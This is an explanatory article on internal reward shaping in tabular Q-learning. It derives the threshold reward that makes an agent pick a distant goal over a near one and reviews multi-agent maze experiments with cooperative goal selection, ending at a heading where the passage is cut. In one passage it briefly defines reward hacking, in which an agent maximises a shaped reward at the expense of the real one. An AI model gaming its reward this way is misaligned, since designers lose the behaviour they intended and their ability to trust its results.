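# Internal reward shaping to steer reinforcement learning agents toward chosen distant goals

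## Why does a reward-maximising agent go to the nearest goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. After each action, the agent's surroundings (the environment) change and the agent receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that led to larger rewards. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robot arms this way, and more recently language models.

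Reward shaping means changing the reward so that an agent learns faster or learns to do something else. A designer can add something to the reward or build a rule into the agent that computes a different one. One use is to steer the agent toward a chosen goal. When two goals give the same reward, a standard agent goes to the nearer one, but a designer may have good reason to send it to the farther one. For example, if two robots share a warehouse with two loading bays, one of them has to make the longer trip.

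### A corridor with two goals

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of nine cells. A near goal, N, is three steps to the left of its starting cell, and a distant goal, D, is five steps to the right. Entering either goal gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives no reward.

The agent's *state* is the cell it stands in, and its *actions* are left and right. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. "Always go left" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every cell. N and D are *terminal states*, which means that entering either one ends the run, or *episode*, and the agent returns to the start for the next one. If N were not terminal, the agent could collect 10 there, then walk the eight cells to D and collect another 10, so it would not have to choose between them. This task is a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state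 and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

Total reward cannot separate the two goals, since it is 10 either way. The *discount factor* separates them. Written γ, it is a number from 0 to 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards after that shrinking:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The reward on the first step counts in full, the reward on the second step counts γ times, and so on, which is also how *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) defines the return of an episode. Set γ to 0.9. The agent enters N on its third step, so N is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. It enters D on its fifth, so D is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. The agent goes left. (Some authors discount the first step as well, which turns the two figures into 7.29 and 5.90. Both shrink by the same tenth and the ranking stays put.)

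The agent goes to the nearest goal, N, because its designer chose a discount factor γ below 1. N is otherwise no better than the distant goal, D, and the two would tie if γ were exactly 1.

Designers discount future rewards partly to keep totals finite. In a task with no natural end, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to infinity, but at γ = 0.9 it adds up to 10, and an agent can compare finite numbers. Designers also usually want the agent to hurry, since a maze runner that wanders for ten thousand steps before reaching the exit is not much use. A small penalty for every step would create the same preference for the nearer goal without discounting.

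### How the agent learns which way to go

The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onwards under a particular policy. A *Q-value* is slightly more specific: it belongs to a state and an action together, and it is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats in any state. For an agent that acts optimally after the first move, the corridor has these Q-values, with cells numbered by their distance to the right of the start:

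| Cell | −2 | −1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| Go right | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The two numbers from the previous calculation are in the column for the start. One cell to the right, both goals are four steps away and the Q-values tie, so the corridor has more than one optimal policy. Some go left from that cell and others go right. From cell 2 onwards, moving toward D has the higher Q-value. An optimal policy leads to whichever goal is closer to the agent's current position, so the agent goes to N from the start because N is closer, not because it prefers N itself.

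An untrained agent has none of these numbers. Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the state the agent reached. The "max" term is the largest table entry for s′. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate from this step and the old entry, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the entry.

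Suppose α is 0.1 and every entry starts at zero. The agent steps left from cell −2 into N. The reward is 10 and nothing follows a terminal state, so the entry for that step becomes 0 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 1. In the next episode the agent takes the same route. Stepping from cell −1 to cell −2 earns no reward, but cell −2 now has an entry of 1, so the entry for going left from cell −1 rises to 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.09. After many more visits, the entries for going left settle at 10 for cell −2, 9 for cell −1 and 8.1 for the start.

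Reward spreads backwards from the goal in this way, one cell per visit if the agent walks straight there. It first reaches the start on the third visit to N, but only on the fifth visit to D. The agent is also more likely to find N first, because it wanders randomly while all entries are still zero, and a random walk from the start ends at N five times out of eight. N therefore has both a higher discounted value and a head start in learning. Given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate, Q-learning converges on the true Q-values in any finite task, so the head start disappears but the higher value remains.

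The same pattern appears in *Reinforcement Learning with Internal Reward for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Uwano, Tatebe and colleagues, 2015), which studied pairs of agents in small three-by-eight grids with two goals. In its worked example, at the cell where the paths to the two goals split, the Q-value for the nearer goal converges to r and the Q-value for the other, two steps farther away, converges to rγ². With r = 10 and γ = 0.9, these values are 10 and 8.1. Both agents head for the same goal, but the researchers wanted one agent at each.

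### External, internal, shaping and intrinsic

The update rule has a single reward term, r, and uses it in the same way whatever its source. This makes shaping easy, but it has also led to careless terminology.

*External reward* is the reward the environment gives, which is 10 at N and 10 at D. *Internal reward* is the reward the agent learns from, which it computes from the external reward and whatever else it has recorded, such as step counts. *Directionality Reinforcement Learning to Operate Multi-Agent System without Communication* (Uwano and Takadama, 2021) uses the term this way, and its agents use the internal reward in place of the external one in the Q-learning update. An earlier paper from Takadama's group, *Designing Internal Reward of Reinforcement Learning Agents in Multi-Step Dilemma Problem* (Ichikawa and Takadama, 2013), had agents estimate internal rewards from external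 ones so that they would not get in each other's way.

A *shaping reward*, F, is an extra term that a designer adds to the external reward, R, during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the agent as training on R + F while the designer still scores it on R alone. Replacing R outright is a different mechanism, and the theorems about added rewards do not automatically cover it. In the corridor, the learner gets identical updates whether the designer adds an F of 5 at D or replaces the 10 there with a 15, but the original 10 remains the measure of success only in the first case.

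An *intrinsic bonus* is a shaping reward for something other than the task, typically novelty or surprise. The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow argued that rhesus monkeys must have a drive to manipulate things, because they would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without food or any other reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues explained that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including the ones for food, which depend on how hungry it is, so being internal does not distinguish intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones. They also searched by computer for the reward functions that best served an agent's evolutionary fitness. They found a continuum in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness, with no sharp computational line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward.

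The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are still used loosely. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a reward extrinsic if it comes from the environment and intrinsic if the learner assigns it to its own experience. A language model's reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the correct tags counts as intrinsic in that paper, even though a designer chose the tags and the reward has little in common with a monkey's curiosity. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, avoid the problem by using "pseudo-reward" for both shaping rewards and intrinsic bonuses. It is safer to ignore the adjective and check what the agent receives, what it receives it for, and whether this adds to the external reward or replaces it.

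### Changing the best goal, or finding it

People add rewards for two quite different purposes, and a lot of confusion comes from running them together.

The first is to change which goal is optimal. In the corridor as described, a designer who wants the agent at D has no use for better exploration. An agent that had explored every cell a million times would hold accurate Q-values, and those would send it left. The numbers themselves have to change. Add an F of 5 on entering D, and D is worth 15 × 0.9⁴ = 9.84 from the start, which beats 8.1. (There is an exact threshold reward at which the choice flips, and it depends on the reward at N, on γ and on how many extra steps D takes.)

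The second purpose is to help the agent find a goal that is already optimal. If the environment gives a reward of 20 at D instead of 10, D is worth 13.12 from the start, and every optimal policy goes right from there. The agent may still spend a long time at N. It probably found N first, which raised its entries for going left. If it mostly takes the action with the highest entry, it rarely steps right, and reaching D takes several such steps in a row. The problem is search rather than the ranking of the goals, and some reward along the way to D might solve it.

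Bahrpeyma organises the theory of shaping around two similar questions: when does a solution to the shaped task remain a solution to the original one, and when is the shaped task easier to solve? The first has firm answers under stated conditions, but theory has much less to offer on the second. The first question treats a change of optimum as something to prevent, which is the normal attitude in the field. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), for example, warns that a second reward term, added for speed, may alter the set of optimal policies and have unintended consequences. The best-known remedy, potential-based shaping, is a form of F that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This makes it suitable for the search problem, but also means it cannot make the agent in the original corridor turn right.

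In practice the two purposes overlap somewhat. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that an agent with limits, such as being able to plan only a few steps ahead, often should not have the same goals as its designer. In one of their tasks, the designer counts worms eaten, while the agent's internal reward also includes a bonus for actions it has not taken recently. Within a range of planning depths, an agent with this reward eats more worms than one rewarded only for eating them. The internal reward changes which behaviour is best for the agent, and this helps it do better at the designer's goal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a different reward.

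Whether F distorts the agent's behaviour therefore depends on what the designer wants. Lidayan and colleagues describe reward-hacking as settling into behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one, which is a clear definition as long as everyone agrees that the real reward is what matters. In the corridor with an F of 5 at D, the agent turns right and earns an external return of 6.56 when it could have had 8.1, about a fifth less. A designer who wanted as much external reward as possible would be right to call F a mistake. But a designer who needs an agent at D because another one is already on its way to N gets the intended behaviour in exchange for 1.54 of external return. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the designer has to state the intention before anyone can judge whether F distorts anything.

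## How large must an internal reward be for the distant goal to win?

In the corridor, an extra reward of 5 at D turned the agent right, but any extra reward above 2.35 would have been enough. This threshold comes from comparing the discounted values of the two goals.

### The threshold reward

Call the chosen goal g and its rival o. Let r_g and r_o be the rewards that the agent learns from at the two goals, and let t_g and t_o be the number of steps to each by the shortest route. An agent that walks straight to g receives r_g on step t_g and nothing before that, so g is worth r_g·γ^(t_g − 1). *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) uses the same expression, and takes the larger of the two discounted values where two rewarded targets compete. The agent therefore prefers g if

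r_g·γ^(t_g − 1) > r_o·γ^(t_o − 1)

Dividing both sides by γ^(t_g − 1) leaves

r_g > r_o·γ^(t_o − t_g)

The right-hand side is the threshold reward. When g is farther away than o, the exponent is negative, so the threshold is higher than r_o. In the corridor, the threshold is 10 × 0.9^(3 − 5) = 10/0.81 = 12.35. At that reward, D is worth 12.35 × 0.9⁴ = 8.1 from the start, as much as N. Only the difference between the two distances matters, so the threshold would be the same if N were 103 steps away and D were 105.

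This derivation assumes that moves always succeed, that both goals are terminal and that ordinary steps carry no reward or penalty. If they do, the derivation must compare whole returns. For example, with a penalty of 1 for every step that does not enter a goal, the threshold at D rises to 14.69 because the walk to D incurs two more penalties.

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-based Planning Agents*, give a condition of this broader kind for agents that plan with a model of their environment. If the goal can be reached within J steps, the agent is certain to reach it in that time when the goal's reward, discounted by J steps, exceeds the total discounted reward of every route that misses the goal. For D, the threshold is again 12.35 with J = 5, and 16.94 with J = 8. The second figure is higher than the agent needs because the condition discounts the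 goal as if the agent arrived only at step J. An and colleagues also criticise the common practice of giving the goal an arbitrary large reward such as 9999, which fails if some other state has a similarly large reward.

With several rivals, g has to beat all of them, so the highest threshold is the one that counts. Uwano and colleagues stated the rule for two goals. The general version is in Uwano (2020), in *静的・動的環境における通信なしマルチエージェント強化学習の協調行動を導く合理的目的設定*, a doctoral thesis on getting agents to cooperate without communicating:

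internal reward at g = max over all o ≠ g of [ r_o·γ^(t_o − t_g) ] + δ

The constant δ is the margin. Suppose the corridor had a third goal with a reward of 9, in an alcove one step from the start. The threshold against it would be 9/0.9⁴ = 13.72, so this goal would determine the internal reward at D even though N has a larger reward.

Without δ, the goals tie. Uwano and Takadama remark that the agent then learns to reach the other goal. This is likely if the agent found that goal first, but a tie does not guarantee it. An et al. treat a tie as a random pick between the goals, so the agent's chance of reaching the chosen goal is below 1.

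The rule can also do harm if a designer applies it to the near goal, N. For an agent assigned to N, it sets the reward at 10 × 0.9² + δ, which is 8.2 when δ is 0.1. This is less than the 10 the environment already gives, and it cuts N's lead over D at the start from 1.54 to 0.08. Uwano and colleagues note that an agent whose assigned goal is already the nearer one does not need an internal reward.

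### Will the agent change its mind on the way?

The agent chooses again in every cell, but once it sets off for D, it won't turn back. Suppose the agent prefers g and takes one step along a shortest path towards it. Its distance to g falls by exactly one. Its distance to o falls by at most one, because if the new cell were two steps closer to o, a route through that cell would have been shorter than the agent's shortest route to o. So t_o − t_g stays the same or rises, and the threshold r_o·γ^(t_o − t_g) stays the same or falls. A reward above the threshold at the start therefore stays above it in every later cell on the path.

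In the corridor, each step to the right takes the agent away from N and lowers the threshold by 19%. In a maze where the routes to both goals share a stretch before they fork, the threshold stays constant up to the fork and then starts to fall.

The proof covers only cells on a shortest path from the start to g. Elsewhere the threshold can be higher:

| Cell | −2 | −1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
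|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Steps to D | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Threshold at D | 18.82 | 15.24 | 12.35 | 10 | 8.1 | 6.56 | 5.31 |

With an internal reward of 13 at D, the agent moves right, toward D, from the start cell and every cell to the right of it, but from cells −1 and −2 it goes to N. The reward at D would have to exceed 10/0.9⁶ = 18.82 for the agent to choose D even from the cell beside N.

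Uwano's thesis claims that the rule works from any state, but its proof has two faults. One is that an exponent has the wrong sign. The proof gives the value of heading for g as the internal reward times γ^(t_any − t_g), where t_any is the number of steps from the start to the state in question. The agent still has t_g − t_any steps to go, so that should be the exponent. With the sign reversed, a goal would be worth more the farther away it was. The proof would also give a threshold of 8.1 at D, so D could win with a smaller reward than N. The rule itself has the correct sign, so the reversal seems to be a slip in the proof.

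The "any state" claim still fails after the sign is corrected. In the proof, t_any cancels from both sides of the inequality, so the condition looks the same everywhere. But t_g − t_any is the remaining distance to g only if the state lies on a shortest path from the start to g, and likewise for o. Only states on shortest paths to both goals meet both requirements, such as those on the shared stretch before a fork. In the corridor, only the starting cell does.

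This is good enough for many uses. If every episode begins in the same cell and the trained agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, it never enters the cells where D loses. It will enter them while exploring during training, but the "max" term in the Q-learning update prevents a random detour to N from lowering the Q-value for going right. The higher thresholds matter if episodes can begin anywhere or if something can knock the agent off course. The internal reward at D would then have to be above 18.82, so δ would have to exceed 6.47.

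Several papers study how to find rewards that work in every state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), Sowerby, Zhou and Littman used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find rewards. The designer names a target action for each state, and the program finds rewards between −1 and 1 that make this action beat every alternative by as much as possible. They also drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, and only 5,000 (0.05%) produced the target policy. The optimisation method in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also uses the gap between the best action and the next best in each state. It guarantees that any policy optimal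 under the designed reward is also optimal under a reference reward. To use it in the corridor, a designer would first need a reference reward that already favours D.

### How much margin is enough?

At the start, the value of D exceeds that of N by δ·γ^(t_g − 1). With a margin of δ = 0.1, this lead is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066, while the values themselves are about 8.1. Any positive lead is enough once the Q-values are exact, but a learning agent works with estimates, and underestimating the value of D by 1% would reverse the choice.

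A small margin also delays the switch to D. Suppose the entries on the way to N have settled, and the entry for stepping right from the start begins at zero and covers a tenth of the remaining distance to its final value on each visit (α = 0.1). Even if the entries farther along the route to D have also settled, this entry takes 46 visits to overtake N's 8.1 when δ is 0.1, 25 when δ is 1, and 8 when δ is 10. In practice those farther entries are still rising too, so the agent needs more visits. Uwano and colleagues' analysis allows any positive margin, yet some of their maze agents failed with margins below 1.

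Uwano's thesis points out that how the agent picks its actions also matters. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value except for a fixed share of random moves, so a tiny lead has the same effect as a large one. Under Boltzmann selection, a larger lead makes an action more likely, and a temperature setting controls how random the choices are. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 0.066 makes the agent move to the right from the start state only 52% of the time. A δ of 1 raises this to 66%, and a δ of 10 to 94%.

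The last figure is lower than the lead between the goals alone would suggest. With a δ of 10, D is worth 6.56 more than N from the starting position, but stepping left is only 2.79 worse than stepping right, because an agent that has stepped left can turn round and still go to D. The difference in value between the best action and the second best is called the *action gap*, and estimation errors must exceed it to make the wrong action look best. Sowerby and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95 and a single reward of 1 at the far end has an action gap of only about 0.0024. The gap rises to 0.0485 if the designer replaces the goal reward with a reward of −1 for every step. A step penalty would also widen some of the gaps in the corridor, but it would raise the threshold at D.

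The margin δ must be larger relative to the rewards, so scaling up all the rewards does not help. Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the action gaps by 100, and *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used this fact to test whether small gaps explain poor performance at low discount factors. But the threshold and the errors in a Q-table that starts at zero grow by the same factor, so an ε-greedy agent would need just as many visits as before.

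The margin also shrinks with distance. If D were 50 steps away, a δ of 1 would give it a margin of only 0.006 at the start, and a margin of 1 would require a δ of about 175. This is a reason to choose δ based on the size of the maze, as Uwano's thesis recommends. A very large δ is a risky default because a large margin also makes mistakes harder to undo. Uwano and colleagues observe that an agent can hardly correct itself once it has settled on the wrong goal by a large margin.

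### The price of extra distance

The threshold grows exponentially with the number of extra steps. The table shows how many times the near goal's reward the distant goal has to pay:

| Extra steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 194 | 13 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 169 | 2.73 |

At γ = 0.9, the threshold doubles about every 6.6 extra steps, so a goal 50 steps farther away than N would need a reward of more than 1,940 to beat N's reward of 10. At γ = 0.99, it doubles only about every 69 steps, and 100 extra steps multiply it by 2.7. For long detours, a designer who is free to change γ may therefore prefer to raise it rather than inflate the reward.

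### Random moves

If moves can fail, the number of steps to a goal varies between attempts, so the factor γ^(t − 1) must be replaced by its average over the possible arrival times. Suppose each move in the corridor has a 20% chance of leaving the agent where it is. Each cell of progress then multiplies a goal's value by 0.878 on average instead of 0.9, and the threshold at the start rises from 12.35 to 12.97. Uwano's agents use the smallest number of steps they have recorded, which eventually comes from a run with no failures. The rule would therefore still give 12.35 plus δ, and the margin δ would have to cover the difference of 0.62.

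Using the average number of steps also gives the wrong threshold. If a conveyor carries the agent from the start to D in either one step or nine, with equal probability, the average is still five, but the threshold is 11.33. This is because, compared with a five-step trip, a one-step trip raises the discounted reward more than a nine-step trip lowers it. An agent that used the average would set the reward a little higher than necessary. An agent that used its best recorded trip would compute a threshold of 8.1 and need a δ of more than 3.2 to make up the difference.

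A move that pushes the agent backwards can make it switch goals. An agent that sets off for D with an internal reward of 13 will go to N instead if it slips from the start into cell −1, where the threshold is 15.24. The earlier proof relied on the triangle inequality, which means that going to a goal through another state is never shorter than the shortest route. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) proves that a version of this holds with random moves too, if distance is based on the discounted time an agent can expect to spend in a state. The preference for D then persists after one step, but only as an average over the cells where the agent might land. To be sure that the agent still prefers D after every slip, the designer has to check the condition in each cell the agent might reach. Sowerby and colleagues' linear program can do this if it has the probabilities of all the moves.

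Even then, the agent may slip all the way into N. An and colleagues say that no reward can guarantee that the agent reaches the goal if moves are random. Random moves also make it less clear what the designer should want. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, ask whether a 5% better chance of reaching a goal is worth an 8% higher risk of hitting an obstacle. They settle for a policy if no other policy reaches the goal sooner and more surely while also avoiding the obstacles for longer.

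### Wrong distances

The rule depends on t_g and t_o, and an agent that is still exploring may have the wrong values for both. If moves are reliable and the maze does not change, the agent's shortest recorded route can be longer than the true shortest route but never shorter.

Overestimating the distance to D is fairly harmless. If the agent first reaches D by chance after 30 steps, the rule gives an internal reward of 172 plus δ, and D wins easily. The reward drops as the agent finds shorter routes, although the Q-values it learned from the old reward take time to adjust.

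Overestimating the distance to N is worse. If the agent believes that N is five steps away when it is three, the rule gives 10 + δ, and D loses unless δ is above 2.35. A one-step error requires a δ above 1.23, and a δ of 10 would compensate for an error of up to 15 steps. These amounts grow with the threshold. If D were 50 steps farther away than N, a one-step error would require a δ of 194. In Uwano's thesis, some agents kept outdated step counts after their maze changed, but δ was large enough to compensate for the error.

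In tasks with too many states for a table of step counts, the agent would have to learn distances with a neural network. According to *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025), Monte Carlo methods, which estimate distances from the routes in the data, are limited in their ability to find the shortest ones. If such an estimate doubled both distances in the corridor, to six and ten, the rule would give 15.24 and D would still win. D could lose if the estimate exaggerated the distance to the near goal more than the distance to the far one. The paper's method builds the triangle inequality into the network and adds constraints on individual moves, so that the learned distances come closer to the true shortest ones.

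A designer can also avoid distances altogether. Zhou and colleagues sort states into obstacles, background and goals, and require that

obstacle reward < background reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the agent's return from wandering through background states forever. If N counts as an obstacle and keeps its reward of 10, the designer could give a reward of 1.1 for every ordinary step and 12 at D. Wandering forever is then worth 11, which is more than N and less than D. Even from the cell beside N, going to D is worth 11.53, so D wins there with a reward far below 18.82. The inequality doesn't depend on step counts or the probabilities of the moves. However, the agent has little reason to hurry in the corridor, since a step in the wrong direction at the start lowers its return by only 0.12.

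## What happened when maze agents rewarded themselves for their farthest goal?

Now the corridor has two agents. Agent A starts in the usual cell, three steps from N and five from D. Agent B starts one cell to the left, two steps from N and six from D. Only the first agent to enter a goal gets the reward of 10. Both agents prefer N, so B gets there first, A arrives a step later and earns nothing, and the pair earns 10. If either agent goes to D instead, the pair earns 20, but finishing takes five steps if A goes and six if B goes.

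So A should go to D, and an internal reward above the threshold would send it there. It is harder to work out that A is the agent that should go, especially if the agents cannot exchange messages. Keiki Takadama's group at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo has worked on this kind of problem for more than a decade, mostly in small grid mazes.

The group's early method used the agent's past rewards rather than distances. Ichikawa and Takadama subtracted the agent's average reward so far from each external reward, and the agent learned from the difference. Ichikawa's 2014 doctoral thesis, *モデルに内在する問題に対するマルチエージェント強化学習の設計*, describes the kind of task this suits. Two agents share a grid with two goals. Each receives 10 if A ends at goal 1 and B at goal 2, or 5 if they end the other way round. The 5s are easier to find, so ordinary Q-learning agents settle for them. If an agent has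 received 5 nine times and 10 once, its average is 5.5, so another 5 counts as −0.5 and another 10 counts as 4.5. The small negative reward for the easier option encourages the agent to keep looking for the better one.

This does not help in the corridor, where both goals give 10 and subtracting the same average leaves them equal.

Ichikawa also tried adjusting the discount factor, γ, in a task where two agents had to pass each other in a narrow passage, one of them stepping aside into a recess. Ordinary Q-learning agents succeeded in 90% of 100 runs on a small map and 72% on a larger one. Typically, when they failed, one agent had settled on its route early and the other never reached its goal. Ichikawa had the agents tell each other how settled their choices were. If the difference grew too large, either the more settled agent lowered its γ or the less settled one raised its own. With suitable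 settings, either change brought the success rate to 100% on both maps. Using the learning rate instead to slow down the more settled agent left some failures.

### One hundred small mazes

In 2015, Uwano and colleagues built 100 mazes of 3×8 cells, each with two starting cells and two goals. Whenever one of the two agents found a shorter route to a goal, it stored the number of steps and sent it to the other agent. Both agents therefore had the same table of four distances and could work out which goal each should go to. An agent assigned to its farther goal gave itself the threshold reward plus δ for reaching it.

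The discount factor was 0.9 and the external reward was 10. The agents trained in each maze with 10 random seeds, for 10,000 episodes per seed. The exploration rate was 0.7, so most moves were random. Uwano and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is higher than normal, but they wanted the agents to search the whole maze.

They tested four cases, which differed in what the agents knew and whether they could both enter the same goal:

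| | Agents know all distances from the outset | Agents have to discover the distances |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cannot enter a goal that the other has reached | Case 1 | Case 3 |
| Both agents can enter the same goal | Case 2 | Case 4 |

In cases 1 and 2, with δ set to 10, the agents cooperated in every maze, while ordinary Q-learning agents often did not. This is good evidence for the threshold rule, because these agents had the correct distances and only needed the right reward.

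The agents failed in the same two mazes in cases 3 and 4. Uwano and colleagues think this happened because the agents had not reached every goal often enough to find the shortest routes. The agents also reset all their Q-values whenever they found a shorter route, so finding one late left them little time to relearn. In case 4, the agents had fewer failures with 30,000 episodes, but the researchers considered that much training impractical.

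They also compared margins of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. Some agents with margins below 1 failed even when they had all the distances. In one maze, for example, the agents failed with a margin of 0.1 but succeeded with a margin of 10.

The internal reward also worked with Profit Sharing, an older learning method that credits every step on the path to a goal after the agent reaches it. The results were good but somewhat worse than with Q-learning, which is better at finding shortest routes.

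### Choosing a goal without messages

The agents in these mazes still had to send each other step counts. *Multi-Agent Cooperation Based on Reinforcement Learning with Internal Reward in Maze Problem* (Uwano, Tatebe and colleagues, 2018) presents one method that needs less communication and another, Profit Minimizing Reinforcement Learning (PMRL), that needs none.

Uwano describes it in detail in the 2020 thesis. A PMRL agent observes only its own cell and its own reward. It knows nothing about the other agent's position or plans. After an episode in which it reaches a goal, it does the following:

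1. If it reached the goal in fewer steps than ever before, it stores the new number.
2. It updates the *goal value* of the goal it was aiming for. The goal value is an average over all updates. An episode counts as the stored number of steps if the agent got the reward, and as zero if another agent got there first.
3. It picks the goal with the highest goal value as its next target. With a small probability, it picks a random goal instead.
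4. It sets the internal reward for the target to the threshold plus δ. If it ends up at a different goal and is the first one there, it learns from the external reward as usual.

The goal value is therefore roughly the distance to a goal multiplied by the share of races the agent wins there. If each agent always arrived first, A's goal values would be 3 for N and 5 for D, and B's would be 2 and 6. Both agents start by aiming for D, the goal with the lower discounted reward, which explains the "profit minimizing" in the name. A needs five steps to reach D and B needs six, so B keeps losing and its goal value for D falls. Once B wins fewer than a third of the races at D, that value drops below 2, its value for N, and B switches to N. A keeps winning at D and stays there.

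The random choices matter too. Suppose A has settled on N and B on D. Each agent gets its reward every time, so neither has a reason to change. But if A occasionally tries D at random, it discovers that it can get there before B. Its goal value for D rises towards 5, above its value of 3 for N, and A switches to D. B then starts losing at D and switches to N.

Multiplying distance by success can also make a goal look too attractive just because it is far away. If D were 20 steps from A and N only three, A would keep going to D as long as it won more than 15% of the races.

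### Why it works for two agents, and when it may not

Uwano proves that two PMRL agents with two goals find the arrangement in which the last agent finishes soonest. The proof assumes that the agents' distances to the goals all differ, that the agents never block each other and that learning continues indefinitely.

If two agents are both closer to goal X than to goal Y, ordinary Q-learning would send them both to X. Under PMRL, both aim for Y. Agent A, the one closer to Y, gets there first, and agent B ends up at X. The only other way to split the goals is to send A to X and B to Y. B would take longer to reach Y than A does, because A is closer to Y, and longer than B takes to reach X, because X is B's nearer goal. Both agents therefore finish sooner under PMRL than B would under the other split.

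This argument only covers agents that compete for the same near goal. Uwano points out that ordinary Q-learning is enough when the agents have different nearest goals, but without communication, a PMRL agent lacks the information to distinguish the two cases. Suppose B starts three cells to the right of A, two steps from D and six from N. If each agent went to its nearest goal, both would finish within three steps. PMRL agents can instead settle on the opposite goals, with A taking five steps to D and B taking six to N. Each would win every time because its rival is at the other end of the corridor, so updates to their goal values would never correct the mistake.

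In one of Uwano's experiments, three agents did not all have the same farthest goal, and PMRL took eight or nine steps when four were enough.

*Comparison Between Reinforcement Learning Methods with Different Goal Selections in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Uwano and Takadama, 2017) compared PMRL with Yielding Action Reinforcement Learning (YARL), which should avoid such swaps. In YARL, agents use ordinary Q-learning until they have a conflict. The agent closest to the disputed goal then learns to go to its next closest goal. If the two agents have different nearest goals, YARL doesn't redirect either one. In the original two-agent corridor, however, YARL would make B give up N and walk six steps to D, so the pair would finish one step later than with PMRL.

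Uwano and Takadama varied the starting cells, the goals, the size of the maze and the number of agents. They report that PMRL always led to cooperation, while YARL needed fewer episodes to reach it. They conclude that only agents in conflict should have to cooperate. By that standard, PMRL makes more agents cooperate than necessary, because it directs every agent to a far goal whether or not there is a conflict.

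### From two agents to five

For the thesis, Uwano first tested PMRL in five two-agent mazes, with 30 runs of 50,000 episodes in each and a margin δ of 10. By the end, the agents took the shortest solution in every run, but ordinary Q-learning did not find it in any run.

It is unclear why Q-learning never worked. Only the first agent to reach a goal gets the reward, so if an agent keeps coming second at the near goal, its Q-value for that goal should fall below its Q-value for the far one. In the corridor, A would switch to D without any internal reward once it won fewer than 81% of the races to N, because 0.81 × 8.1 is 6.56, the value of D. Uwano also doubts whether Q-learning was a suitable comparison and proposes testing a version in which the agents share their rewards.

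Profit Sharing was a stronger baseline. In these tests, its agents got a reward only if they all ended at different goals, and the reward was larger if they finished sooner. This gave them information about what the group needed, which PMRL agents had to work out for themselves. In ten random two-agent mazes with 10 runs each, PMRL still had the better median in three mazes and the same median in six. Its median was worse in the remaining maze, where one agent was equally far from both goals. The proof assumes that these distances differ, and in this maze the two goal values came out almost equal.

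Uwano also repeated the test of the margin δ with PMRL. The smallest margin, 0.1, again gave unstable results. A margin of 10 led to the fastest learning, but one run sometimes went wrong, and Uwano suspects that the random choice of goals was the cause. A large margin protects the agent's choice from noise, but it also strengthens the effect of a bad target. When an agent picks another goal at random, it gives itself a large internal reward there, and near a fork in the maze a single episode may then be enough to change its route.

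With five agents, PMRL mostly failed. Uwano gave the agents 500,000 episodes in each of ten random mazes, again with 10 runs per maze. A result of 100 steps, the maximum, means the agents did not all reach separate goals. The median was 100 in every maze, so at least six of the ten runs failed in each. The best runs succeeded in 7 to 16 steps. Profit Sharing failed in every run.

Another experiment in the thesis points to the choice of goals as the main problem, although Uwano suggests that more training might help. In this experiment, the designer limits each agent to a certain number of its nearest goals, so that all agents have the same farthest goal, as in the two-agent proof. With these limits, 28 of 30 runs in a five-agent maze found the shortest solution after only 50,000 episodes. Most runs with unrestricted PMRL failed, even though it used the same rule for the internal reward. The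 agents could evidently learn to reach a distant goal, but without the limits they often chose the wrong one.

But the designer has to know every agent's distance to every goal to set these limits, and could use that information to assign the goals directly.

### The best run out of ten

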